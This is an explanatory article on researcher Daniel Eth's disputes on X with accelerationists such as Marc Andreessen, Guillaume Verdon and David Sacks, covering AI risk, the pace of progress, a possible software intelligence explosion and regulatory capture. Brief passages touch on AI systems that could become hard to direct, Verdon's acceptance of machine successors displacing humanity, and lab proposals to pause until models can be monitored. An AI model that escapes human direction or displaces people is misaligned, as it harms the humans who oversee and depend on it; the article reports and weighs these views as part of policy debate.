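# Daniel Eth's disputes with accelerationists and AI safety critics on X

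## Who Daniel Eth is and whom he argues with

Daniel Eth is a researcher who studies what would happen if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. He regularly argues about AI policy on X (formerly Twitter), and since late 2025 he has also written on Substack. His opponents are mostly accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, with little or no regulation aimed at its risks. They disagree with Eth about how dangerous advanced AI is, how soon it will come, whether regulation mainly protects the companies it regulates, and whether the industry's money will decide which AI laws the United States passes.

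### Career and self-description

Eth came to these arguments from research. He worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that ran from 2005 to 2024. Sandberg (2024) wrote what he called "an epitaph" for the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Much of the institute's work concerned existential risk, the risk of human extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's future. Eth also helped to map the debate over catastrophic AI risk as a network of hypotheses, with lines showing how belief in one affects belief in another.

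In 2023 he published an introduction to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. He wrote it for readers with no background in the field and argued in it for more research on the problem. In March 2025 the research organisation Forethought published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, in which Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether AI that does AI research could keep speeding up its own progress.

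Eth describes himself as "pro-America, pro-tech, & pro-AI safety". Many of his opponents hold that the last of these is incompatible with the other two. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reports that debates about AI safety tend to split between people who want to pause or heavily restrict development and optimists who oppose limits on innovation. Under that division, anyone who wants rules for AI counts as an opponent of technology. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made this charge explicitly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names of a six-decade campaign "against technology and against life". Others add a patriotic objection. In January 2026 David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, warned that too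 much "pessimism" could lose America the AI race, as Bove reported in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (2026).

There is some evidence that Eth means the whole label. On 19 April 2025 Eth commented on *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of very rapid AI progress in which a pause saves humanity. He wrote that the pause worked only because it came after roughly human-level AI and before superintelligence. Had it come earlier, he argued, "America would have ceded its lead for nothing" and everyone would have died anyway. He was interpreting a story, so the post is weak evidence about the laws he would support. Still, someone who simply disliked technology would be unlikely to complain that a pause could come too soon. An accelerationist could reply that laws should be judged by their effects, and that a law that slows AI harms technology whatever its supporters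 call themselves. The label doesn't settle that dispute, but it does mean that opponents have to argue about particular safeguards instead of Eth's loyalties.

### The case for acceleration

Accelerationists argue that faster AI development brings economic growth, scientific breakthroughs and national advantage. According to Fortune (2025), they also argue that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is inevitable, the United States should build it before China does.

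Andreessen made the argument a moral one. He wrote that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Developed societies are losing population and resources are limited, he argued, so lasting growth has to come from technology. He called AI a "universal problem solver" and said the problems it could solve include many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He concluded that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die by preventing the AI that could have saved them is "a form of murder".

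Most people already accept a modest version of this. A regulator who holds back a working drug for a year bears some responsibility for the patients who die waiting. But the regulator is also weighing the chance that the drug kills people, and the equivalent chance for AI matters a great deal, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would mean 60 million deaths, the same expected loss as a 0.75% chance of killing everyone. So if the delay cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save lives on balance, even without counting future generations. Andreessen's conclusion follows only if the danger is very small or if delay does little to reduce it. He estimates neither, and tells worried readers that "their fears are unwarranted".

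Andreessen also argues against letting officials choose the speed. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he holds that buyers and sellers have the knowledge of what people need, so a central planner has to decide with very little of it. His historical example is nuclear power, whose stunted growth he blames on the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a new technology should wait until its makers can show that it is safe. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, with the rest going to society.

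That last figure matters because critics point to Andreessen's money. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* objected that he was fighting a strawman, since most of his critics like technology and want a say in how companies use it. It added that leaving that conversation to markets favours venture capitalists over everyone else. An investor may keep only a small share of an enormous gain and still have strong reason to resist rules. Andreessen's financial interest is a good reason to check his premises, but it does not show that any of them is false.

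### Guillaume Verdon and e/acc

Guillaume Verdon supports similar policies for stranger reasons. He is a Canadian physicist and the founder of Extropic, a start-up that The Atlas Society described as developing chips to make AI faster and more energy-efficient. He posted anonymously on X as Beff Jezos until a Forbes article revealed his name, as the host recounts at the start of the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. Under that pseudonym he co-founded e/acc, or effective accelerationism, an online movement that treats accelerationism as a philosophy. The name is a retort to effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources, many of whose members worry about AI. Andreessen put "e/acc" in his Twitter handle and listed the Jezos account first among the "patron saints" in his manifesto.

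Verdon set out his current position at length in a 2026 interview on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast. Starting from thermodynamics, he argues that living things last by capturing usable energy, and that they capture more of it by getting smarter. He therefore measures a civilisation's progress by the energy it harnesses. He rejects pleasure and suffering as measures because, he says, no objective quantity in physics corresponds to them. His slogan "accelerate or die" sums up his claim that groups that stop adapting lose out to groups that adapt faster.

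The weak step is the one from physics to ethics. Selection for systems that capture energy may explain why they spread, but it gives nobody a reason to want them to. Verdon also accepts implications that most people would not. He expects some future intelligences to have no tie to humans, says he is at peace with that, and wants people to think about the persistence of machines as well as making them serve people. Andreessen, by contrast, assures his readers that "all the machines work for us".

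Verdon's case against central control does not depend on his physics. He says "doomers", a mostly hostile label for people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, are "trying to kill variance" by giving up unpredictable breakthroughs to avoid unpredictable disasters. He argues that markets explore many paths at once, while a central authority, however clever, can try only a few. A real pause would also require someone to police every large computer on Earth. In his view, that role would attract people who want power and create a single point of failure. He most fears a large gap in AI capability between one company or country and the rest, because the stronger party could predict and dominate the weaker. He wants to spread the technology widely, especially through open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

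This is the part of accelerationism that safety advocates have most reason to take seriously, since many of them fear concentrated power too. Verdon also handles that worry better than Andreessen does. On a podcast in late 2025, Andreessen called AI "hyperdemocratizing" because some 600 million people already used it. Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* makes the obvious reply that mass use is what would give influence to the few who control the systems. Verdon wants to distribute that control, but he has no answer for cases where wide access is itself the danger, for instance if many people could use a capable model to make a weapon. He mostly replies that obsessing over bad outcomes helps bring them about.

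He used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks that some balance is necessary, with a few broad rules from the top. But he told Manifold that "no regulation is best" until people understand how the technology works.

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, challenged Verdon on this in a debate in March 2026. The episode notes to the a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) contrast Verdon's e/acc, which holds that progress is the only path forward, with Buterin's d/acc ("defensive" or "decentralized" acceleration), which calls for going faster but carefully, for fear of losing control. According to a news item on Coinlive, Buterin said that he did not oppose artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) but thought it would be safer if it arrived in eight years rather than four. Both men like technology and distrust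 concentrated power, but they disagree about whether anyone can or should steer the pace of progress. Verdon is inconsistent on this. He told Hsu that "you don't actually have the power to stop progress", yet he campaigns against people who might stop it, and boasts that the world is "way more steerable than you think". If campaigners can steer AI policy towards speed, they can presumably steer it towards caution too.

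Andreessen's firm, a16z, produced the debate through its cryptocurrency arm and released it again in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). The believers and the investors are allies, but the investors can reach more people.

### Three kinds of opponent

They are different people, however, and an argument that works on one may not work on another. A committed e/acc believer such as Verdon disagrees with Eth partly about values. Better evidence that machines could displace humanity would not change the mind of someone who finds a machine successor acceptable. The phrase "pro-tech, & pro-AI safety" partly answers that view, because it combines enthusiasm for technology with concern about who survives.

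Eth argues with investors who campaign on AI policy, as much about conduct and incentives as about AI. Much of the dispute's vocabulary comes from their campaigns. The investors complain of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators are bent to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Sacks, himself a venture capitalist, has accused the AI company Anthropic of seeking it. Many of the investors want preemption, a federal law that overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. On 26 May 2025 Eth was "surprised and pleased" at a hint that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed one such plan, a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The investors also fund super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Andreessen Horowitz backs the largest in this field, Leading the Future.

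Technical sceptics doubt the forecast. The best known is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and dismisses talk of extinction. Such a sceptic need not care about free markets or the energy budget of civilisations, and the right results could in principle change his mind. Eth tends to reply on these questions with trend lines, estimates and stated counterarguments.

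### How the argument runs, and what survives of it

Most of the dispute consists of short posts, jokes and quote-posts, in which a user reproduces someone else's post with a comment on top. Verdon told Manifold that he writes short posts because "nobody reads it" when he tweets anything long and nuanced, whereas he can send out a hundred short posts a day. He believed that the site's algorithm rewarded both violent agreement and violent disagreement, so he deliberately took the position furthest from the prevailing one, in what he called "a memetic war for real estate in people's minds". A Beff Jezos tweet may therefore not be Verdon's considered opinion.

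Eth does the same, but more lightly. His profile on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, advertises "AI alignment & memes", and a typical joke from November 2025 is that a jog in a certain pair of sneakers counts as a training run. He can also be sharp. On 9 November 2025 he wrote that Andreessen was "so dogmatically against working on decreasing risks from AI" that he had mocked the pope, who had asked AI builders to cultivate moral discernment. An hour and a half later Eth wrote that Andreessen was "doubling down on mocking Catholics". The criticism has some substance, since the pope had appealed to conscience rather than asked for a law, so Andreessen was objecting to more than clumsy regulation. It doesn't address how large the risks are, which Eth discusses in threads, or chains of linked posts. On 27 March 2025 he wrote at least eight posts on the question in his Forethought report, two of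 which open with the word "counterargument".

Reposts and archive pages often preserve Eth's words but not what he was answering. Andreessen's side of the quarrel over the pope is missing, and so is the LeCun quotation that Eth said in May 2025 he thought of "every now and then". Another post from that month begins "On the first point", but the points themselves are missing. Some archives also list his posts beneath news stories, but this does not show that he had read the stories or was replying to them.

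## Whether AI risk is real and progress is fast

Some accelerationists call the fear of AI a religion. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen described the AI risk movement as a cult and asked what could prove its predictions wrong. A belief can attract zealots and still be true, though the comparison has some surface appeal because predictions of the end of the world have a long religious history. The useful part of his challenge is the demand for claims that evidence can count against.

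Eth had published a list of such claims in February 2023, in an explainer that the course provider BlueDot also uses, as Eth's *Alignment introduction*. It has five steps:

1. Advanced AI is possible.
2. It might arrive within decades.
3. It might be hard to direct.
4. Poorly directed advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity.
5. People can do things now to reduce the danger.

Three of the steps contain a "might" or a "could", and Eth's conclusion is similarly modest, that research on directing AI is worth doing. A reader who gives steps two, three and four a one-in-five chance each, assuming the steps before them hold, ends up with a 0.8% chance of catastrophe. If catastrophe means extinction, this is about how much a year's delay would have to reduce the risk to offset the harm of delaying, according to the rough calculation about Andreessen's "murder" charge. A year's delay would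 not remove the whole risk, so this reader should probably oppose the delay and still want to fund the research.

Eth's opponents reject different steps of the argument. LeCun accepts the first, but he doubts that large language models will get there, which calls the second into question, and he dismisses the fourth. Andreessen rejects the third when he assures readers that the machines will work for us. His complaint that slowing AI kills people does not refute the fifth, which is only about taking precautions, many of which need not slow anything. Verdon accepts the first two steps. He rejects the fourth because he does not regard machine successors as a catastrophe, and he distrusts any version of the fifth that involves central control. The charge that the whole argument is a religion does not address any of the five steps.

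### Andreessen and the pope

In November 2025 the dispute turned to religion. Pope Leo XIV had written to the Builders AI Forum, a two-day meeting at the Pontifical Gregorian University. In the Vatican's *Message of the Holy Father* (2025), he wrote that innovation can be "a form of participation in the divine act of creation". He asked AI builders to make "moral discernment" central to their work, and gave Catholic education and compassionate healthcare as examples of such work. He did not mention extinction, regulation or slowing down. He posted the central passage on X on Friday 7 November, according to *ICYMI* (2025), a press release from the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group.

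Andreessen reposted it with a picture and no argument. Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen Deletes Post Criticizing the Pope After Backlash* describes the picture as a screenshot of a GQ journalist looking sceptical while interviewing the actress Sydney Sweeney. According to *The Pope Offers Wisdom*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the journalist had earnestly asked Sweeney about criticism of a jeans advertisement, and the journalist's face had become shorthand for a humourless moraliser. Andreessen later deleted the post and several days of other posts. One defender called the deleted posts light-hearted. Another, the investor Shaun Maguire, said Andreessen "can back up his ideas to any level of depth".

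Eth took it as more than a joke. He called Andreessen dogmatic and wrote a caption, marked as imagined, in which Andreessen reacts to the pope with "this is an attack on me and everything I stand for". In another post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Eth warned readers not to "confuse vice with competence".

The picture is poor evidence for Eth's reading. Eth accused Andreessen of opposing work on "decreasing risks from AI", but the pope had spoken of justice and reverence for life in such general terms that someone might mock them just because they dislike moralizing. Andreessen's other writing supports Eth better. The manifesto lists risk management among the enemy's ideas, and Nonzero gives an example of how Andreessen handles objections. He dismissed old worries about outsourcing by pointing to record employment and wages worldwide in late 2019, but the worry was about jobs moving between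 countries, which worldwide figures don't measure. It is fair to call someone dogmatic if he keeps answering a question his critics did not ask, though he may still be right about AI.

### Claims that progress is stalling

Andreessen's demand for a test is easier to meet on the speed of progress, because Eth made predictions about it that could have failed. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people were disappointed and concluded that AI progress was slowing. Two days after the release, Eth conceded that the model fell short of OpenAI's hype, but wrote that it was "*exactly* in line with extrapolations from prior AI advancements". He advised people to discount OpenAI's future statements and still expect fast progress.

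The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, provides a check. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists scores of 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), 146.8 for o3 (April 2025) and 150.0 for GPT-5 (August 2025). The pace was about 14 points a year from o1 to o3 and about 10 from o3 to GPT-5. So "exactly" was too strong, although o3's score is uncertain by two or three points either way, which is enough to hide the difference. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then scored 154.0 in November 2025, which returned the pace to about 14 points a year.

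The forecast proved more accurate than the adverb. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in 2026. Even spread over the fifteen months to November 2026, that 16-point gain is about 13 points a year. The comparison is rough because Epoch re-estimates its scores as it adds benchmarks, but progress doesn't appear to have stalled under any version of it.

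Another argument for a slowdown is that each further gain takes many times more computing power (compute) than the last, so the gains must run out. Eth replies that if output = input^*a*, with *a* below 1 so that returns diminish, and inputs grow exponentially at rate *g*, then output also grows exponentially, at rate *ag*. With *a* = 0.1, doubling output takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the input. But if inputs quadruple every year, output still grows by about 15% a year and doubles every five years.

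The algebra is correct, so a sceptic has to dispute the assumptions. If output rises with the logarithm of input instead of a power of it, exponential growth in inputs produces only linear progress. The argument also assumes that inputs keep growing exponentially, which somebody has to pay for.

People who say "2030 or bust" think that growth in compute has driven recent AI progress and will hit limits of money, power and chips around 2030, so advanced AI will either arrive by then or take much longer. On 25 May 2025 Eth cited an Epoch finding that better algorithms for pretraining (the first and largest stage of a language model's training) had contributed about half as much to progress as growth in compute. If growth in compute contributes 1 unit of progress a year and better algorithms contribute 0.5, then ending compute growth would cut progress from 1.5 units a year to 0.5, a threefold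 slowdown. Eth called this "a decent amount, but not enough to say '2030 or bust'".

He also called the calculation naive, and it could be wrong in either direction. The factor of three may be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since written in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added on X that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations each, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If algorithms now contribute twice as much as compute, halting compute growth would slow progress only by a factor of 1.5. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it for experiments, so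 a freeze would also slow the search for better algorithms, which Eth's subtraction leaves out. Even so, "bust" would be accurate only if that search nearly stopped.

The newest data show progress speeding up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so the result may not hold for other kinds of text.

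Sceptics have a stronger case about practical work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that top Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This is a good reason to doubt that a model with a high score can do a colleague's work competently. It is weak evidence against Eth's claims, which were about how fast models improve, not how good they already are.

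### The software intelligence explosion

In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson asked whether progress could become much faster still. If AI systems took over all research on AI software, better software would make them better researchers, and they could then improve the software again. Diminishing returns would work against this cycle, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Eth and Davidson asked which effect would be stronger, conservatively assuming that the stock of computing hardware stays fixed.

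The answer depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, puts the threshold at *r* = 1. In a simple model, software that is twice as good lets the same hardware do twice as much research. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling of software takes about 11% less time than the one before, so progress keeps accelerating until it nears some physical limit. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer, so progress slows and the explosion ends.

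Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the past growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Eth and Davidson drew heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, according to the follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Eth and Davidson concluded that returns might be high enough for an explosion. In his thread of 27 March 2025, Eth wrote that "this one could go either way". He added that if an explosion did happen, radically superhuman systems could follow within months of AI research being almost fully automated.

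The thread also raised two objections. One is that past software progress may have depended on ever more hardware for experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates this effect by giving compute a weight of two-thirds in research and labour one-third. Compute grows at 1.3 and labour at 0.85, so total inputs grow at about 1.15. Software improves at about 1.1, so *r* is about 0.96, already just short of the threshold. But in a software intelligence explosion only labour grows, and because it has a third of the weight, effective returns are about 0.3, far too low.

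This objection is serious, but it depends mostly on the two-thirds weight given to compute. If cleverer researchers can get the same information from fewer or smaller experiments, that weight overstates how much compute limits progress. This is hard to determine from past data because labs added people and chips at the same time. The article therefore proposes experiments such as randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers.

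Eth's other objection was training time. If every major advance needs a training run of several months, a lab can fit only a few into a year. More efficient algorithms partly solve this, because an algorithm that needs a quarter of the compute lets the same hardware finish the same run in a quarter of the time. But a lab that uses the gain to train faster cannot also use it to train a stronger model, so training time would probably slow an intelligence explosion without ruling one out.

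Davidson has since considered a newer concern that some algorithms help only in very large training runs. Estimates of *r* would then be too high, because some of the gains attributed to the algorithms would have come from scaling up. In an illustration with invented numbers, a company's new algorithms look about 3 times as efficient as the old ones when it compares successive models, and 2.5 times when it holds compute fixed. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, which would keep the error small, and asks them to publish data that would show how large it is.

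There is now some evidence that the feedback loop has started. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of the current speed-up. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

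A doubled pace does not show that *r* is above 1, because people still direct the research and compute is still growing. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged in 2021–2025. Even allowing for the different baselines, that is a much larger change than METR's twofold speed-up, which suggests that something other than coding limits progress.

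### Speed, danger and the timing of a pause

All of this evidence concerns the second of Eth's five steps. Fast progress is a reason to expect advanced AI soon, but it does not show that such AI would be hard to direct or that failing to direct it would be catastrophic. LeCun could be wrong about timelines and still hold that engineers will build machines they can control. Andreessen could use the same evidence to support his own side, since the sooner AI can cure diseases, the more deaths each year of delay would cause. Support for the third step has to come from how models behave in training and testing, and Eth's posts about GPT-5 and compute do not provide it.

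The speed of AI progress affects how bad a control problem would be, if there is one. Developers test a system and fix its faults before they build a stronger one. In a software intelligence explosion, they might have only months to do this between AI that matches human researchers and AI that far surpasses them.

The pause in *AI 2027* falls in that interval, which is why Eth thought it succeeded. His warning that an earlier one would have wasted America's lead sets him apart from the usual picture of a "doomer" as someone who would stop AI immediately, whatever the consequences. He did not explain why in the post, but one plausible reason is that a country's lead is limited, and researchers can learn more about dangerous systems when they have something close to one to study. Supporters of an early pause could reply that an agreement that included China would give up no lead and would allow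 years of research. Eth's point is much stronger against an early pause by one country than against a joint one.

His position also makes timing very important, and someone inside a fast-moving field would have to recognise the right moment. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A lab would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A model could therefore become much more capable at that stage without any change in its pretraining loss.

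## Whether AI regulation serves the companies it regulates

When leading labs design limits for the whole industry, like the ones Pachocki proposed, they might choose rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. Critics call this regulatory capture. Accelerationists usually mean one form of it, in which big companies want strict rules because small companies can't afford to follow them.

### Why strict rules might suit large companies

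The argument starts from costs that don't grow with a company's size. Suppose a law obliges every AI developer to spend $5 million a year on safety staff, audits and lawyers. A start-up with $5 million in revenue would have nothing left. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*), would spend less than 0.01% of its revenue. Large companies also have the lobbyists and technical staff to help write the rules, and they will tend to recommend practices they already follow. Warnings of catastrophe help the rules pass, because few politicians want to have voted against a law meant to prevent one.

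AI regulation can serve the companies it regulates even if nobody is lying. a16z describes a coalition of "baptists and bootleggers", an economist's term that refers to Prohibition, when Baptists supported bans on alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers profited from them. Andreessen applied the term to AI in June 2023, in *Why AI Will Save the World*. That October, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source models.

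Ng's version is harder to answer than the argument about compliance costs. Many start-ups build their products on models that a larger company gives away. If a law makes it risky to give a model away, those start-ups lose their supplier, even if the law exempts them from every duty.

### Sacks's case against Anthropic

David Sacks applied the general argument to Anthropic. On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, shared an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and urged AI developers to tell the public what worried them. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

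Anthropic's record does not support the claim about the states. Mowshowitz points out in *AI #138 Part 2* that Anthropic had no part in originating the state bills. It had asked California's legislators to weaken SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers liable for catastrophes they failed to take reasonable care to prevent, and even then it did not endorse the bill. The only state bill he remembered Anthropic endorsing outright was SB 53, a milder California law that Sacks himself had praised a week earlier as a possible national model.

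Others defended Clark's sincerity. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, wrote that "it's obvious they are sincere", and the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that nobody would publish an essay that sounded so strange to ordinary readers unless they believed it. They are probably right, but this answers only the charge of fear-mongering, because regulation can serve companies even when its advocates are sincere, as the Baptists were.

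Sacks came close to conceding the point about motives. On the All-In podcast on 27 March 2026, after leaving his post as AI czar, he said that Anthropic wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models". According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site, he also said that the company might be acting from ideology rather than a desire to freeze out competitors. If Anthropic sincerely wants rules that are too strict, its opponents have to show that the rules are too strict, and accusing the company of regulatory capture adds little to their argument.

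He returned to the theme in August 2026, when he warned that "a DMV for AI" would leave models in long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China. By then he had better evidence, because Amodei had gone much further than Clark, who in October 2025 had asked for transparency and compared it to food labels. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei wrote that the government should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments. An approval process can delay a competitor by months, a much heavier burden than labeling. So "permissioning regime" was a poor description of the laws Anthropic had backed in 2025, but it is a fairer description of what Amodei now wants.

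Kahn replies that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. This shows that rules and competition can coexist, but a frontier AI company also needs a billion dollars' worth of chips. His better point is that the car industry is concentrated mostly for reasons other than regulation. Amodei says much the same of AI, where the cost of computing favours large companies with or without regulation. A newcomer that can pay for a frontier training run can also pay for the safety paperwork, but it is less clear whether it could withstand a long wait in a regulatory queue.

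### Exemptions and public opinion

Amodei's main defence is that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. Peter Goettler, who runs the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that rules based on model size or computing power "inherently favour large players". Mowshowitz, in *AI #132 Part 2*, calls this a "zombie lie", since such rules apply only to large players.

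Mowshowitz is right about compliance costs. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If those duties cost $5 million a year, the smallest company subject to them would pay 1% of its revenue, and the start-up in the earlier example would pay nothing. A company just under the threshold would have some reason to stay there, but this is a much smaller problem than bankrupting newcomers. Exemptions do not answer Ng's objection, though, because the companies that release the best open models are often large. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. Whether a law does both depends on its details, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who defended Clark, admits he doesn't know when a model becomes too powerful to release openly.

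Supporters of regulation also cite polls. In surveys that the journalist Kelsey Piper collected, large majorities across party, income and education wanted AI companies to be liable for a wide range of harms, including harm from a chatbot's advice. Mowshowitz thinks such broad liability goes much too far and could make chatbots unworkable. The polls suggest that Anthropic did not have to create the demand for regulation, since much of the public wants stricter rules than the company has proposed. They are weaker evidence that any given law is wise, since Prohibition also had the support of many voters.

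### Effective altruism and the OpenAI board

Sacks also attacks what he calls the "doomer industrial complex", the network of AI safety groups funded by a few rich donors with ties to effective altruism. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, made a more careful version of this complaint in October 2025. He asked why organisations such as Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, paid for most forecasts of AI timelines, and how many employees of safety groups put the chance of catastrophe below 10%. Mowshowitz answered that hardly anyone else wants to fund the forecasts. He added that Open Philanthropy had given $863,143 to Arvind Narayanan, one of the sceptics Krishnan had told safety groups to listen to.

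Krishnan's question is fair, because people who share funders and assumptions can share blind spots. Two of the main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. But both men were funding work on AI risk before Anthropic existed, so it is hard to explain their giving as a way to protect that investment.

Critics of effective altruism often point to November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the movement, and many people in Silicon Valley concluded that effective altruists' fears about AI had nearly destroyed the company. In November 2025, Eth posted that effective altruism had been made a scapegoat for the crisis.

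The testimony of Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four, mostly supports Eth. In a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, complaints that did not depend on any belief about AI risk. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

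Other parts of the deposition fit Eth's post less well. Sutskever recalled Toner saying that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. He also said that the board had discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge, and that Toner had seemed the most supportive. Concern about AI may have affected how far some directors were willing to go once the crisis had begun, but "effective altruism did it" is still a bad explanation of why the board fired Altman.

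### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters made the compliance-cost argument that start-ups could not follow fifty different sets of rules. Vice President J.D. Vance added the partisan argument that preemption would keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future, as *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Schneier, 2025) reports.

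The size of the threat to start-ups was in doubt. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws often cited more than 1,000 state bills. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reviewed them. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #123* that Adler found about 40% were not really about AI and some 90% of the rest placed no specific requirements on developers. Adler estimated that at most 40 or so a year mattered for frontier AI. About 80% of state bills never become law, which leaves roughly eight. Eight bad laws could still do damage, but opponents could fight those eight without suspending nearly all state AI laws for a decade.

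Eth was pleasantly surprised in May by a hint that Amodei opposed the moratorium, which suggests that he had not expected the head of a leading lab to defend state laws. Amodei confirmed his opposition in The New York Times on 5 June. He called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" and objected that it would "tie the hands of state legislators" without any national plan to replace their work, according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*.

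Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* described the same article as an incumbent's attempt to reduce competition. The theory is coherent, since a patchwork of state laws would cost a small company a larger share of its revenue. But the patchwork would give Meta the same advantage, and the American Edge Project, a group closely linked to Meta, spent at least a million dollars promoting the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, made the opposite of the capture argument, saying that the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

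Blackburn negotiated a compromise and then abandoned it, and on 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since the moratorium had come close to passing days earlier. Eth's explanation, which Mowshowitz came to share, was that many senators switched sides once a majority was against the provision, and the party then aimed for a unanimous vote to hide its divisions.

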